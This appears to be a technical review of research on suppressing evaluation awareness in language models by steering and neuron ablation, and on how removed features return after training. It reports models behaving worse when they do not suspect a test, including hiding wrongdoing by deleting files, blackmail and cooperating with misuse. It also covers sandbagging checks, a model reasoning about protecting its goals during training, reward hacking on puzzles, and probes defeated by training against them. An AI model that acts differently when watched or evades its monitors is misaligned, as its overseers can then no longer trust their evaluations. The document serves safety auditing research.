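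In one honeypot, an AI at a company has been passing proprietary techniques to students. It learns that a compliance scan could expose this and that it can delete the files without leaving a log. The unedited model refused to delete them and didn't mention a test. After Anthropic subtracted the testing-versus-conversation vector, the model did its routine tasks and deleted the files. Anthropic takes this as a hint that the unedited model refused partly because it was aware of the test, even though it didn't say so. But the edited model didn't reason about the deletion, which is unusual when an unedited model misbehaves, and Anthropic accepts that the edit may simply have impaired its reasoning.

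Anthropic ran the same experiment on an earlier training snapshot of the model, which mentioned tests less often and sometimes misbehaved without any edit. Almost every vector cut the snapshot's stated awareness to zero. Misaligned actions increased more than in the final model, and their rate on the honeypots sometimes exceeded Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness probably accounts for some, but not all, of the improvement in behaviour during training.

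Longer audits, in which another model plays the user over many turns, gave a similar result. Anthropic ran 50 scenarios and subtracted the vectors at a lower strength, since the original strength damaged the model's responses. Subtracting either the "fake or suspicious content" direction or the vector for fictional versus real scenarios increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the largest increases were well above those from subtracting random directions. The edited model mostly went along with harmful instructions and didn't pursue harmful goals of its own. Its rate of concerning behaviour never exceeded that of Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1.

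These edits don't show whether the same features affect the unedited model. To find out, Anthropic sampled ten responses to each honeypot from the earlier snapshot and looked at the four dictionary features whose activation on such tests had grown during training. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features' activations predicted good or bad behaviour only slightly better than chance. If evaluation awareness explains much of the variation in behaviour, these four features don't capture it.

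### Claude Opus 4.6

In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, all the vectors come from prompt pairs. Anthropic subtracted them at every layer with a strength of 0.1, where 1.0 corresponds to the average length of an activation in the middle layer. Strange outputs remained negligible up to roughly this strength. The residual stream carries each shift into later layers, so the shifts can add up to much more than a tenth of an activation's length.

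Anthropic computed the control vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. These vectors control for the general effects of steering better than random dictionary features do, because Anthropic used the same method to compute the vectors under study.

Only the testing-versus-conversation vector had a clear effect in the automated audits. It reduced stated awareness of being tested and moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from application developers. The edited model misbehaved more often than unedited Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but less often than Sonnet 4.5. The other three awareness vectors and the controls had much smaller effects.

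In other scenarios, about research sabotage, blackmail and framing someone for a crime, misaligned behaviour stayed near zero even where the model mentioned tests much less often. Scores for deceiving users and for sycophancy also stayed near zero. Anthropic then looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. Subtracting awareness or refusal vectors made no significant difference to accuracy on two sets of biology questions.

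Anthropic also checked whether the edit had removed unstated awareness in the blackmail scenario. It sampled 50 tokens from each response and used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. If any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test, Anthropic counted the response as aware. The rate was very high before the edit and substantially lower after it, but still fairly high.

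This way of counting is sensitive to errors. If the oracle wrongly reported awareness on 2% of tokens, and its errors were independent, 64% of the responses without any awareness would still count as aware. The fall after the edit is therefore more informative than the level that remained. Some suspicion may still have survived the edit, so the near-zero blackmail rate can't show how the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test.

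Anthropic offers two explanations for the increase in cooperation with misuse. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Alternatively, the model may detect misuse partly by assessing whether a request is a test, in which case the edit would have disabled a safeguard that also works with real users.

### A model with a known answer

Anthropic can't check these results directly, because nobody knows how its models would behave in the same scenarios if they took the scenarios to be real. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* by training a model to behave differently in tests and in deployment in a known way. The two settings differed in whether the model wrote type hints, which are optional notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds.

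Hua and colleagues first trained the model on documents stating that it uses type hints during evaluation but not in deployment, and that a certain cue always means a test. They then sampled the model's responses in evaluation settings and trained it on those with type hints. A successful edit should therefore make the model write code as it does in deployment, even with the cue in the prompt.

Steering had this effect with a vector that Hua and colleagues computed from the original model, before either step of the training. The vector therefore couldn't have encoded the new habit directly, as one computed after training could have. The edit most likely worked through a representation of testing that the original model already had.

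This is the best evidence that such an edit can reveal how a model behaves in deployment, but the habit was harmless and the model learned it from explicit documents. Because type hints are unrelated to refusal, a vector that weakened refusal as well as evaluation awareness would also have passed this test. In a safety audit, that vector could make the model look more dangerous than it is.

### Unrelated vectors on GLM-5

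In 2026, AISI's Model Transparency Team repeated Anthropic's procedure on GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model. According to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated summary of the team's post, some unrelated vectors changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector meant to suppress evaluation awareness.

One control used two sentences about a woman placing a book on the top or the bottom shelf. GLM-5 typically resorted to blackmail when the team steered it towards "bottom shelf", but when they steered it towards "top shelf", it often avoided blackmail and wrote that it was in an evaluation. The effect was about as large as that of the vector from Hua and colleagues' prompts. The team also tested mathematics and tool use to check that the edits hadn't badly damaged the model's general abilities.

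Stronger steering didn't always have a larger effect, and stated awareness and misbehaviour didn't always move in opposite directions. One vector made GLM-5 less likely to mention tests and less likely to misbehave when it didn't mention one. The AISI team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real differences between behaviour in tests and in deployment, but it urges caution about safety claims based on steering.

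GLM-5 may respond differently from Claude, since the unrelated vectors had small effects on Opus 4.6. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) found that steering test awareness affects safety behaviour differently in different open reasoning models. Results for one model may not carry over to another, so a developer needs to run controls on every model it audits.

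The AISI team also tried changing GLM-5's belief about the purpose of the evaluation, for example from testing safety to testing capability. Early results suggest that this works at least as well as suppressing the idea of a test. In a similar experiment, *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* used 270 prompt pairs to steer a model between expecting an automated grader and expecting a human one. When steered towards the automated grader, the model behaved worse in scenarios about murder and corporate espionage, but slightly better in a blackmail scenario. A model's behaviour may thus depend on who it thinks is judging it and why, which a single "test" direction doesn't capture.

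### Evaluation-awareness neurons

In November 2026, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tried unit ablation instead of steering. They studied Alibaba's QwQ-32B and three training checkpoints of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3, all of which write out their reasoning before they answer. Each model has about 1.77 million MLP neurons. The procedure has four steps:

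1. Give the model harmful requests, and have another language model mark the sentences in its reasoning that suspect a test.
2. For each neuron, compare the average activation on tokens in those sentences with the average on all other tokens in the same reasoning, relative to how much the activation varies.
3. Select the neurons with the largest differences, whether positive or negative.
4. Fix each selected neuron at its average on the other tokens, throughout the prompt, the reasoning and the answer.

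Both averages come from the same responses, so the topic of the request can't explain the difference. Only 3 of the 147 marked sentences for QwQ-32B contained explicit refusal wording, so the neurons weren't simply responding to refusals. Feng and colleagues looked at the write vectors of 20 high-ranking neurons. Nine mainly favoured words such as "test" and "testing", while one favoured words such as "refuse" and "avoid".

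In every combination of model and test in the main experiments, holding 5,000 neurons (about 0.3% of the total) at fixed values reduced the share of responses that stated awareness of being evaluated to at most 1.4%, from between 12.6% and 51.8%. Fixing the same number of other neurons in the same layers had little effect. Fixing the selected neurons also reduced stated awareness on tests that Feng and colleagues hadn't used to find them. Accuracy in science, mathematics and following instructions showed no large decline, although they ran only 100 questions per test, twice each.

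The edit also made QwQ-32B refuse fewer harmful requests. Feng and colleagues compared the edit with subtracting a vector based on Hua and colleagues' prompts. AgentHarm consists of harmful tasks for a model that can use tools, and SorryBench consists of harmful chat requests.

| Test and edit | Responses with stated awareness | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, none | 14.0% | 31.0% |
| AgentHarm, vector subtracted | 11.0% | 23.1% |
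| AgentHarm, 10,000 neurons fixed | 1.5% | 22.3% |
| SorryBench, none | 9.2% | 59.4% |
| SorryBench, vector subtracted | 3.5% | 51.7% |
| SorryBench, 20,000 neurons fixed | 0.0% | 50.4% |

On AgentHarm, subtracting the vector reduced refusals by about a quarter but reduced stated awareness by only three points, which could be due to chance. An auditor who looked only at refusals might conclude that the vector suppressed awareness as effectively as the neuron edit did. Part of the vector's effect on refusals may instead come from the overlap between steering vectors and refusal directions described earlier.

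Feng and colleagues used a linear probe, trained on texts from testing and deployment, to test whether the neuron edit also weakened unstated awareness of being tested. On recorded passages in which the model suspected a test, holding 30,000 neurons fixed lowered the probe's score by 4.09, compared with 0.48 for other neurons. On prompts alone, before the model had written anything, the edit lowered the score by 1.98, compared with 1.07 for other neurons. More than half the effect on prompts could therefore come from disturbing so many neurons. Because the probe was frozen, the experiment can also show only that the signal weakened, not that it was removed.

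### Separating awareness from refusal

Fixing the neurons could reduce refusals through three pathways:

- **Text.** The model no longer writes that it may be in a test, and its answer depends on what it has written.
- **Unstated awareness.** The internal recognition of the test becomes weaker.
- **Direct write.** The neurons themselves write along the refusal direction, so fixing them changes that component whatever the model believes about the test.

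To see whether the missing text alone was responsible, Feng and colleagues looked at SorryBench questions on which QwQ-32B didn't mention a test either before or after the edit. Fixing 30,000 neurons still reduced refusals on these questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing other neurons reduced them only to 54.5%. The missing text can't explain this drop, but either of the other pathways could.

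The weights show which neurons write directly to the refusal direction. Feng and colleagues defined this direction at each layer as the difference between the mean activations on prompts that the model refuses and on prompts that it answers. They called a neuron strongly aligned if its write vector was among the 0.1% in its layer closest to the refusal direction or its opposite. Such neurons were four to six times as common in the selected set as among other neurons, but they made up only 111 of the 30,000 selected.

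The researchers then used projection to separate the direct write from the other pathways. Let *o* be an MLP block's original output, Δ the change that fixing the neurons causes in it, and *r* the refusal direction, scaled to length one. The plain edit produces *o* + Δ. The protected edit projects the refusal direction out of the change:

> protected output = *o* + Δ − (Δ·*r*)*r*

For example, let *r* = (0, 1), *o* = (4, 5) and Δ = (−3, −2). The plain edit gives (1, 3), and the protected edit gives (1, 5). Both change the first coordinate equally, but the protected edit leaves the refusal component at 5. Like the projection described earlier for sparing harmless features in image generators, this one removes a direction from the edit instead of from the activation.

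In one AgentHarm task, a user asks for hateful social media posts urging people to protest at a refugee centre. The unedited model suspected a test and refused. After the plain edit with 30,000 neurons, it published the posts in the test environment. After the protected edit, it refused to write them because of their content and didn't mention a test.

Feng and colleagues used SorryBench to estimate how much each pathway contributed to the fall in refusals. They took the difference between the plain and protected edits as the direct write's contribution, and divided the rest of the fall according to whether the unedited response had mentioned a test. With 10,000 neurons fixed, refusals fell from 59.7% to 54.0% under the plain edit and to 57.3% under the protected edit, so the direct write accounts for 3.3 points of the 5.7-point fall.

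| Neurons fixed | Fall in refusals | Text | Unstated awareness and other internal changes | Direct write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.1 points | 10% | 39% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 5.7 points | 4% | 39% | 57% |
| 20,000 | 9.3 points | 5% | 47% | 48% |

The shares are uncertain, especially for the smallest edit, where the 95% interval for the direct write runs from 0 to 97%, compared with 31 to 64% for 20,000 neurons. The share in the fourth column is an upper limit for unstated awareness, because it includes every other internal effect of the edit. The text's small share may be specific to QwQ-32B, which mentioned a test in only about 8% of these responses. Sonnet 4.5 did so in over 80% of honeypots, so removing the text could matter more for that model.

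Feng and colleagues suggest that safety evaluators could use such an edit if they protect the refusal component. Whether to protect it depends on when the neurons are active. If they also respond to harmful requests from real users, they make refusal more likely in deployment, and an audit should keep that effect. If they are active only when the model classifies a request as a likely test, the effect would be absent in deployment, and the edit without this protection better predicts the model's behavior there. Measuring the neurons' activations on harmful requests that the model classifies as real would help decide between these cases.

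An auditor can limit the problem by fixing fewer neurons. On AgentHarm, fixing 1,000 neurons significantly reduced stated awareness and left refusals close to their original level. Refusals kept falling as more neurons were fixed, although stated awareness was already near zero.

### What a result can establish

If misaligned behaviour rises from 0% to 8% after an edit, the good score depended on something that the edit changed. Controls are needed to tell whether that was evaluation awareness. The 8% does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in deployment, because the researchers chose the edit's strength to produce visible effects and reported the figure from the most effective of several vectors. The edit may also have activated a dormant pathway.

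A handful of unrelated vectors is too few for a good control. Suppose an auditor compares one awareness vector with 19 unrelated vectors of the same length. If awareness vectors were no different from the others, the awareness vector would have the largest effect 5% of the time by chance. With four awareness vectors and the same 19 controls, one of the four would have the largest effect 17% of the time. The auditor should therefore report the whole range of control effects, not just their average. As the bookshelf vector shows, the auditor should also test the controls in both directions.

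An edit that doesn't change behaviour is weak evidence of safety unless the auditor can show that it removed the model's awareness of being tested. Fewer mentions of a test aren't enough to show this, since a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, presented in 2026, found almost no stated awareness in most of the open-weight models it surveyed on similar scenarios. Refitting probes after the edit would be a stronger check, provided the auditor trains them on examples where tests differ from real use in more than topic or style.

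Changing the test avoids some of these difficulties. The same paper reports that awareness depends on how plausible the task is, and that removing system prompt instructions to reflect on the situation eliminated awareness even in capable models. This approach doesn't edit activations, so it can't damage refusal the way an edit can. But it does change the prompt, and the auditor still needs a way to measure unstated awareness.

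### What outside evaluators need

An outside evaluator who can only send prompts and read answers can't repeat any of these edits. AISI could repeat Anthropic's procedure on GLM-5 because the weights are public. With a closed model, the evaluator depends on the developer for the following:

| Task | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Build awareness vectors and unrelated controls | Activations at every layer for prompts the evaluator chooses |
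| Subtract a vector or project out a direction | The ability to change activations while the model runs |
| Find and fix awareness neurons | Neuron activations, the ability to set them, and the full reasoning text |
| Check for unstated awareness after the edit | Activations from the edited model |
| See how awareness grew during training | Earlier snapshots, with the same access |

A developer could provide most of this without handing over the weights. The evaluator would submit prompts, vectors and strengths, and the developer would return the answers and activations. The evaluator could partly verify that the developer applied the edit by checking that, for identical text, the activations with and without it differ by exactly *αv* at the first edited layer.

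The evaluator also needs the model's full reasoning, because a summary may omit a passing suspicion that the model is being tested. To find awareness neurons, the evaluator has to match each sentence expressing that suspicion with the activations on its exact tokens. When Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, it showed most reasoning in full but had a smaller model summarize the longest cases, unless a developer arranged full access.

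Earlier snapshots matter because awareness can change a lot late in training. Feng and colleagues found that OLMo 3 stated awareness at similar rates after the first two stages of post-training. After the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the rate was much higher and more neurons distinguished suspicious sentences from the rest.

Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, give another reason to examine snapshots. They found that GLM-5.3, a successor to GLM-5, sometimes reasons, unprompted, that training could reinforce its current behavior, and takes this into account when deciding how to act. In their examples, the model seems to believe that the goals it is protecting match its developer's. A model with worse goals could reason the same way and behave well during training to keep those goals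 from changing. Højmark and Newman therefore want evaluators to look for such reasoning throughout training, not only in the finished model.

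## How a removed feature comes back

Prompting can bring back a removed feature only if the edit left some trace of it. An edit covers only the units or directions that the developer found, and the model may represent the feature through others when given a different input. Training can restore the feature even after a complete removal, because gradient descent can build a new representation of it. The form of that representation depends on whether the developer keeps the removal in place during training.

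### Reaching the feature with new inputs

A network may represent a feature somewhat differently in each context. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) proposes a way to find directions that still work in new contexts. It models a concept as one direction shared by all contexts plus a separate direction for each context, at right angles to the shared one. If the résumé screener represented gender this way, projecting out the shared direction would leave the gender information specific to first names or sports clubs, for example. In one of the paper's tests, the shared direction carried most but not all of the signal. The best single direction classified 95.8% of cases correctly, while the versions that also learned context-specific parts exceeded 99%.

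Some features need several dimensions even in a single context. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle, starting with Monday at (1, 0). Projecting out the first coordinate leaves each day with a different second coordinate, from −0.97 to 0.97, so a suitable classifier can still identify the day. If the developer projects out the second coordinate instead, only four different values remain, one for Monday and one for each of three pairs of days. Removing all information about the day requires projecting out the whole plane.

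Fel and colleagues found signs of a multidimensional feature in chest X-rays. They trained a linear classifier to detect collapsed lungs on 1,152 images in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a chest drain and nobody else did. The classifier was right in 33.3% of cases on the worst of the four combinations of diagnosis and drain, compared with 56.0% when the training data were balanced. They then penalized the classifier for relying on the drain. Penalizing eight directions worked better than penalizing one, and in several cases matched or exceeded balanced training. Drains differ in side, course and position, which could explain why one direction wasn't enough. The eight directions may also have captured other cues, such as image borders. The comparison with balanced training is rough because there were only 25 test patients per combination.

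*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) shows that readings along orthogonal directions can still be statistically dependent. In the circle of days, for example, if the first coordinate is 1, the second must be 0.

Orthogonal directions that carry the same feature don't necessarily act independently. Suppose *a* and *b* are readings along two orthogonal directions, both equal to 1 when the feature is present, and a later block computes the smaller of 1 and *a* + *b*. The result is 1, and it stays at 1 if either direction is projected out, but falls to 0 if both are. Backup heads, which compensate for an ablation without any training, show the same pattern. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports that refusal can fill a cone of several dimensions and that orthogonality doesn't guarantee independence under intervention.

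### Training with the removal in force

To see what training does to a removed feature, Fel and colleagues used the Waterbirds benchmark, in which a classifier must tell landbirds from waterbirds in composite pictures. In their version, all 2,066 training pictures showed landbirds on land or waterbirds on water, so the background, which was the unwanted feature, predicted the right answer perfectly. The test set showed each of 256 birds on both backgrounds. The main score was worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on its worst of the four combinations of bird type and background.

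The model was DINOv2, an image encoder, with a small classifier on top. Training both in the ordinary way gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. Fel and colleagues estimated a background direction *v* as a difference of means, using 64 birds pictured on both backgrounds. They then tried two kinds of intervention during training.

The first kind removes the background from the activations with plain projection, LEACE or iterative nullspace projection. The second leaves the activations in place and adds a penalty to the training loss when the classifier's score depends on *v*. Three of the penalties are:

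- **Gradient:** the squared rate at which the score changes as the activation moves along *v*.
- **Gradient × Input:** the same rate multiplied by the activation's component *h*·*v*, then squared.
- **Shuffle:** the squared change in the score when the component along *v* is swapped for another image's.

With the encoder frozen, all the penalties brought worst-group accuracy above 94%, and the removals did about as well. A frozen encoder couldn't move the background information elsewhere. The methods differed once the encoder could also learn.

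### Five levels of monitoring

After training, Fel and colleagues checked whether they could still detect the background. They distinguish five levels of monitoring by how much of the original linear probe the auditor may change.

| Level | Monitor | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | The original probe | Nothing |
| L2 | A refitted linear probe at the same layer | The direction |
| L3 | A refitted nonlinear probe at the same layer | The direction and the type of probe |
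| L4 | A probe at another layer | The layer as well |
| L5 | A separate model that examines the input or output | The model as well |

L1 is the frozen probe described earlier, and L2 and L3 are refitted probes. Success at L5 doesn't show that the trained model still represents the feature, because the separate model may have detected the feature on its own. The scores below measure how well a monitor ranks water backgrounds above land ones, with 0.5 again meaning chance.

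### Three outcomes

**Re-encoding.** When the penalty stayed on the original direction, the classifier stopped responding to changes along that direction, but the encoder began encoding the background along a new one. Worst-group accuracy still rose because the classifier relied less on the background. The original probe would no longer have detected the background, but an auditor could have found it again by refitting a linear probe.

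A penalty can also make the encoder stop representing the background. This happened with the Gradient × Input penalty at the last layer when the researchers recomputed *v* every 100 steps. The average activations for land and water merged within each type of bird, and the refitted nonlinear probe failed along with the original one. Under the Gradient penalty, the averages stayed separate, so the background remained readable.

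The difference comes from the factor *h*·*v*, which appears in Gradient × Input but not in the Gradient penalty. The encoder can shrink Gradient × Input by making *h*·*v* small, which means no longer encoding the background along *v*. When Fel and colleagues blocked the gradient through *h*·*v*, the background stayed as readable as after ordinary training. A nonlinear probe can miss a faint trace of a feature, as the earlier experiment with small autoencoders showed. The classifier probably couldn't use such a trace here either, because it reads the same activations with less capacity than the probe.

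**Nonlinear encoding.** After LEACE was applied at layer 9 of the trainable encoder, a nonlinear probe could still read the feature at that layer, scoring above 0.98. The original linear probe scored 0.44 there and a refitted one 0.59, but both worked again within two layers.

LEACE had made the two backgrounds' average activations equal, but the activations still varied in different directions around those averages. Later layers are nonlinear and could use this variation to make the averages differ again. An auditor who tested only layer 9 with a linear probe would have concluded that the background was nearly gone.

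The information may have been in a nonlinear form from the start, so this measurement doesn't show that training moved it there. LEACE doesn't remove nonlinear information, and nonlinear classifiers also recovered attributes from the celebrity faces described earlier, without any further training of the encoder. At this layer, the penalties reached worst-group accuracies between 85.9 and 93.8%, higher than the removals, and kept the original probe's score at 0.98 or above.

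### Why training rebuilds the feature

Fel and colleagues explain re-encoding with a two-layer linear model. In a small example of it, the network receives a legitimate feature *c* and an unwanted feature *u*, which are independent and have variance one. The right answer is *c* + 2*u*. The network stores *c* in hidden dimension 1 and *u* in hidden dimension 2, and its output is

> 1 × dimension 1 + 2 × dimension 2

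The developer now projects out dimension 2 and continues training. The output becomes *c*, so the error is −2*u*. At each step, gradient descent changes the hidden vector that encodes *u* by

> −*η* × (average of error × *u*) × *Pw*

where *η* is the learning rate, *w* = (1, 2) holds the output weights, and *Pw* = (1, 0) is the part of them that remains after the projection. The average of error × *u* is −2, so with *η* = 0.1 the change is (0.2, 0). Dimension 1 now contains *c* + 0.2*u*, and after a single step the output has regained a tenth of its dependence on *u*.

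The old copy of *u* in dimension 2 doesn't change, because no gradient passes through the projection. A new copy starts growing in dimension 1 immediately, even though the removal was perfect, because the output already depends on that dimension. Dimension 1 also carries *c*, so if the developer finds the new copy and projects out that dimension too, *c* is lost as well.

According to the formula, nothing regrows if *u* doesn't help to reduce the error, because the average of error × *u* is then zero. On Waterbirds the background predicted every training label, so the push to rebuild it was strong. In a network with a residual stream, every block below the projection gets the same push.

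The linear model returns to its original reliance on *u* if it is trained for long enough. Stopping early can limit this if the legitimate features partly predict *u*, because the model first recovers some of its lost performance by relying on them. With a correlation of 0.95 and an idealized training rule, stopping at the best moment recovers about 98% of the lost performance, with reliance on *u* at 53% of its original level. If *u* is unrelated to the other features, recovering that much performance brings reliance back to 86%.

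### Re-estimating the direction

If a feature's direction changes during training, a developer can track it by recomputing the direction at intervals, provided the updates come faster than the network rebuilds the feature. With the Gradient × Input penalty on the last layer of DINOv2, recomputing *v* every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and kept it there. With an interval of 5,000 steps, the classifier's use of the background increased again between updates. The network rebuilds the feature faster at higher learning rates, so the interval that works varies between training runs.

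Updating a projection very frequently can have a different result. Fel and colleagues trained a small residual network with six legitimate features and one unwanted feature. The network had one nonlinear block on each side of the projection. The best possible accuracy was 0.806 with the unwanted feature and 0.652 without it. The table shows how well probes could predict the unwanted feature's value (R², where 1 is perfect) and the network's accuracy immediately after a new projection.

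| Interval between updates | Linear probe | Accuracy after a new projection |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps or more | 0.90–0.93 | about 0.50 |
| 10 steps or fewer | at most 0.014 | 0.80 |

At the longer intervals, the network rebuilt the unwanted feature linearly between updates, and each new projection also deleted part of the legitimate features, so accuracy fell below 0.652. At the shorter intervals, a linear probe detected almost none of the unwanted feature, yet the network kept nearly all its accuracy, which required that feature. A nonlinear probe recovered it with an R² of 0.99.

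The nonlinear form is roughly a product of the unwanted feature and a legitimate one. A single neuron can produce something similar. Suppose it computes the larger of 0 and *c* + *u*, where *c* is 3 or −3 and *u* is 1 or −1:

| *c* | *u* | Neuron's activation | After subtracting *u*/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| −3 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −3 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Subtracting *u*/2 makes the average 1.5 for both values of *u*, as a linear erasure would. But a later layer that also receives *c* can recover *u*, because the higher of the two possible results means that *u* is 1 when *c* is 3, and the lower one means that *u* is 1 when *c* is −3.

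Even untrained networks contain such combinations. In a second set of experiments, a nonlinear probe recovered the unwanted feature from an untrained network after a linear erasure, with an R² of 0.94 to 0.95. During training with frequent updates, this part of the activations became about three times as strong, and the block above the projection learned to use it. When the researchers replaced that block with a purely linear output, the network couldn't use the nonlinear form, and its accuracy fell to chance.

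The two sets of experiments differ in the interval at which the rebuilt feature switches between linear and nonlinear form. With an interval of 20 steps, the network rebuilt the feature linearly in the first set, which was a single run, and nonlinearly in all five runs of the second. The switching point evidently depends on details of the network and its training, so a developer can't use these results to find it for another network.

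Fel and colleagues suggest a behavioural test to distinguish the outcomes. The developer applies a new erasure and compares the model's accuracy with the best accuracy possible without the feature. This limit is usually unknown for a real model, so the test needs a good estimate of it, for example from a model trained on balanced data.

### Language models trained against a probe

In Fel and colleagues' language-model experiments, the unwanted feature mostly stayed linear. One experiment used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-9B on arithmetic puzzles, where a forbidden file contained the target number. Under ordinary training, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting a probe's score from the reward almost eliminated this behaviour, and the model solved 96 to 98% of the puzzles honestly.

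The original probe's loss of accuracy depended on how the developers used its score in training. When they used the score only as a number in the reward, the probe's accuracy fell from 98% to between 87 and 90%. When gradients also passed through the score, training could lower the score by changing the activations for the same text, and the probe's accuracy fell to 57%. A refitted linear probe was 97 to 98% accurate in both cases.

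An experiment on harmful answers gave the same pattern. After 400 updates with gradients through the probe, the original probe in one model scored 0.30, so it tended to rank harmful answers below safe ones. Refitted linear probes scored 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers, and nonlinear probes scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher. Each setting had only one run. These methods penalized a feature without projecting it out, so they don't show whether a feature projected out of a large language model would come back in a nonlinear form.

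The original probe can still detect a feature after the feature's direction has changed. The difference-of-means direction for harmfulness turned by about 50 degrees when the reward was computed from a frozen copy of one model, but the original probe still scored 0.84. An auditor should therefore measure how well the probe detects the feature as well as how far the direction has moved.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

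Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), introduced in 2025, also projects out directions during training, to let a model learn a task without relying on an unwanted concept. The main test case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The developer projects out directions associated with this broader change at each training step and stops when training ends.

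Casademunt, one of CAFT's developers, explained in an online comment that the projection has two effects. It changes the activations, which changes what the model still needs to learn, and it blocks gradients through the removed subspace. Casademunt and colleagues tested these effects separately in two models. In one, changing the activations while letting the gradients through worked almost as well as full CAFT. In the other, this didn't reduce misalignment at all, but blocking only the gradients recovered most of CAFT's benefit. They don't know why the models differ.

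Casademunt suggests that a model whose gradients are blocked could still learn to read more strongly from the existing directions or learn other misaligned directions. Preventing a model from using a concept at all may therefore require finding every direction related to it.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) compares CAFT, which projects activations, with GRASP, which projects gradients. GRASP first fine-tunes the model normally and finds the dominant pattern in each weight matrix's change. It then starts again from the original model and projects that pattern out of every gradient. The model keeps whatever it already represented along the pattern but can't learn to rely on it more.

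They also tried gradient projection using a direction derived from labelled examples of aligned and misaligned answers. The table gives results for a coding model with 32 billion parameters. The last column is the share of completions that contain the insecure code the task asks for. This share was 39.9% before fine-tuning. The figures for CAFT come from its original paper.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Task performance |
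|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, directions from principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, directions from dictionary features | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, one pass through the data | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, two passes | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, two passes | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 92.3% |

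With the labelled direction, most of the misalignment returned in the second pass. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute this to the model finding new directions for the misaligned persona. But the model had also learned much less of the task after one pass, so part of the initial success may reflect less training. GRASP's results show that misalignment doesn't always return as a model keeps learning the task.

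GRASP relies on the unwanted feature being the dominant pattern in the weight changes, which won't be true for every dataset. In a test on financial advice from mostly right-leaning Reddit posts, GRASP reduced the model's rightward drift on other political topics by a little over half.

These tasks probably put less pressure on the model to rebuild the feature than Waterbirds did. A model can write insecure code without adopting a malicious persona, whereas Fel and colleagues' training labels rewarded using the background as much as using the bird.

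### Training after the removal

A developer who edits the weights and releases the model no longer controls later training. In the two-layer example, suppose the developer deletes *u* from the hidden weights but doesn't keep projecting dimension 2 out of the activations. The output weights (1, 2) still use both dimensions, so the first training step changes the vector for *u* by (0.2, 0.4) instead of (0.2, 0). The output's dependence on *u* rises to 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 = 1, half its original value. With the projection in force, it rose to only a tenth. A permanent weight edit can thus be easier to undo than an active projection, because the later weights that used the feature are still in place.

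In the best-known test of pruning and retraining, *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned small language models to recognize the names of people, places and organizations. They ranked each model's units by how differently they responded to place names and zeroed the weights of the top half. The numbering suggests that these units were coordinates of the layers' outputs, not neurons inside MLP blocks. They then retrained the models on the original task. The scores combine precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.

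| Model and pruned units | Before | After pruning | Two epochs of retraining | Eight epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name units | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name units | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random units | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all its ability, then recovered most of it within two epochs (passes through the training data). In DistilGPT2, pruning random units did more damage than pruning the place-name units, so the top-ranked units weren't the ones that mattered most for the task. The DistilBERT result is therefore better evidence of a feature being relearned.

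Lo and colleagues also looked for the units that represented place names after the original ones were removed. In DistilBERT, the largest share of strongly responding units moved from the last layer to layer 4. The units that came to represent place names had often responded to something similar before. One had been most active on words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs it also responded strongly to "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus", and after eight it still responded to both the old and new words.

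The shift to earlier layers is less certain than the recovery in performance. Lo and colleagues score units by rank, so after they remove the top half, some of the remaining units must rank highest even if none has changed much. The retraining data also included labels for place names, so the experiment shows that a model can quickly relearn a concept from examples of it, but not that it would do so when trained on something else.

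No study described here compares how fast a feature returns when the same model is trained after unit ablation and after subspace projection. The CAFT results don't provide this comparison either, because both variants project out directions, even when those directions come from dictionary features. The algebra shows only that a completely zeroed neuron stays off, whereas training can refill a direction that the developer projected out of the weights. Neither edit prevents the rest of the network from learning the feature again.

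### Making a removal last

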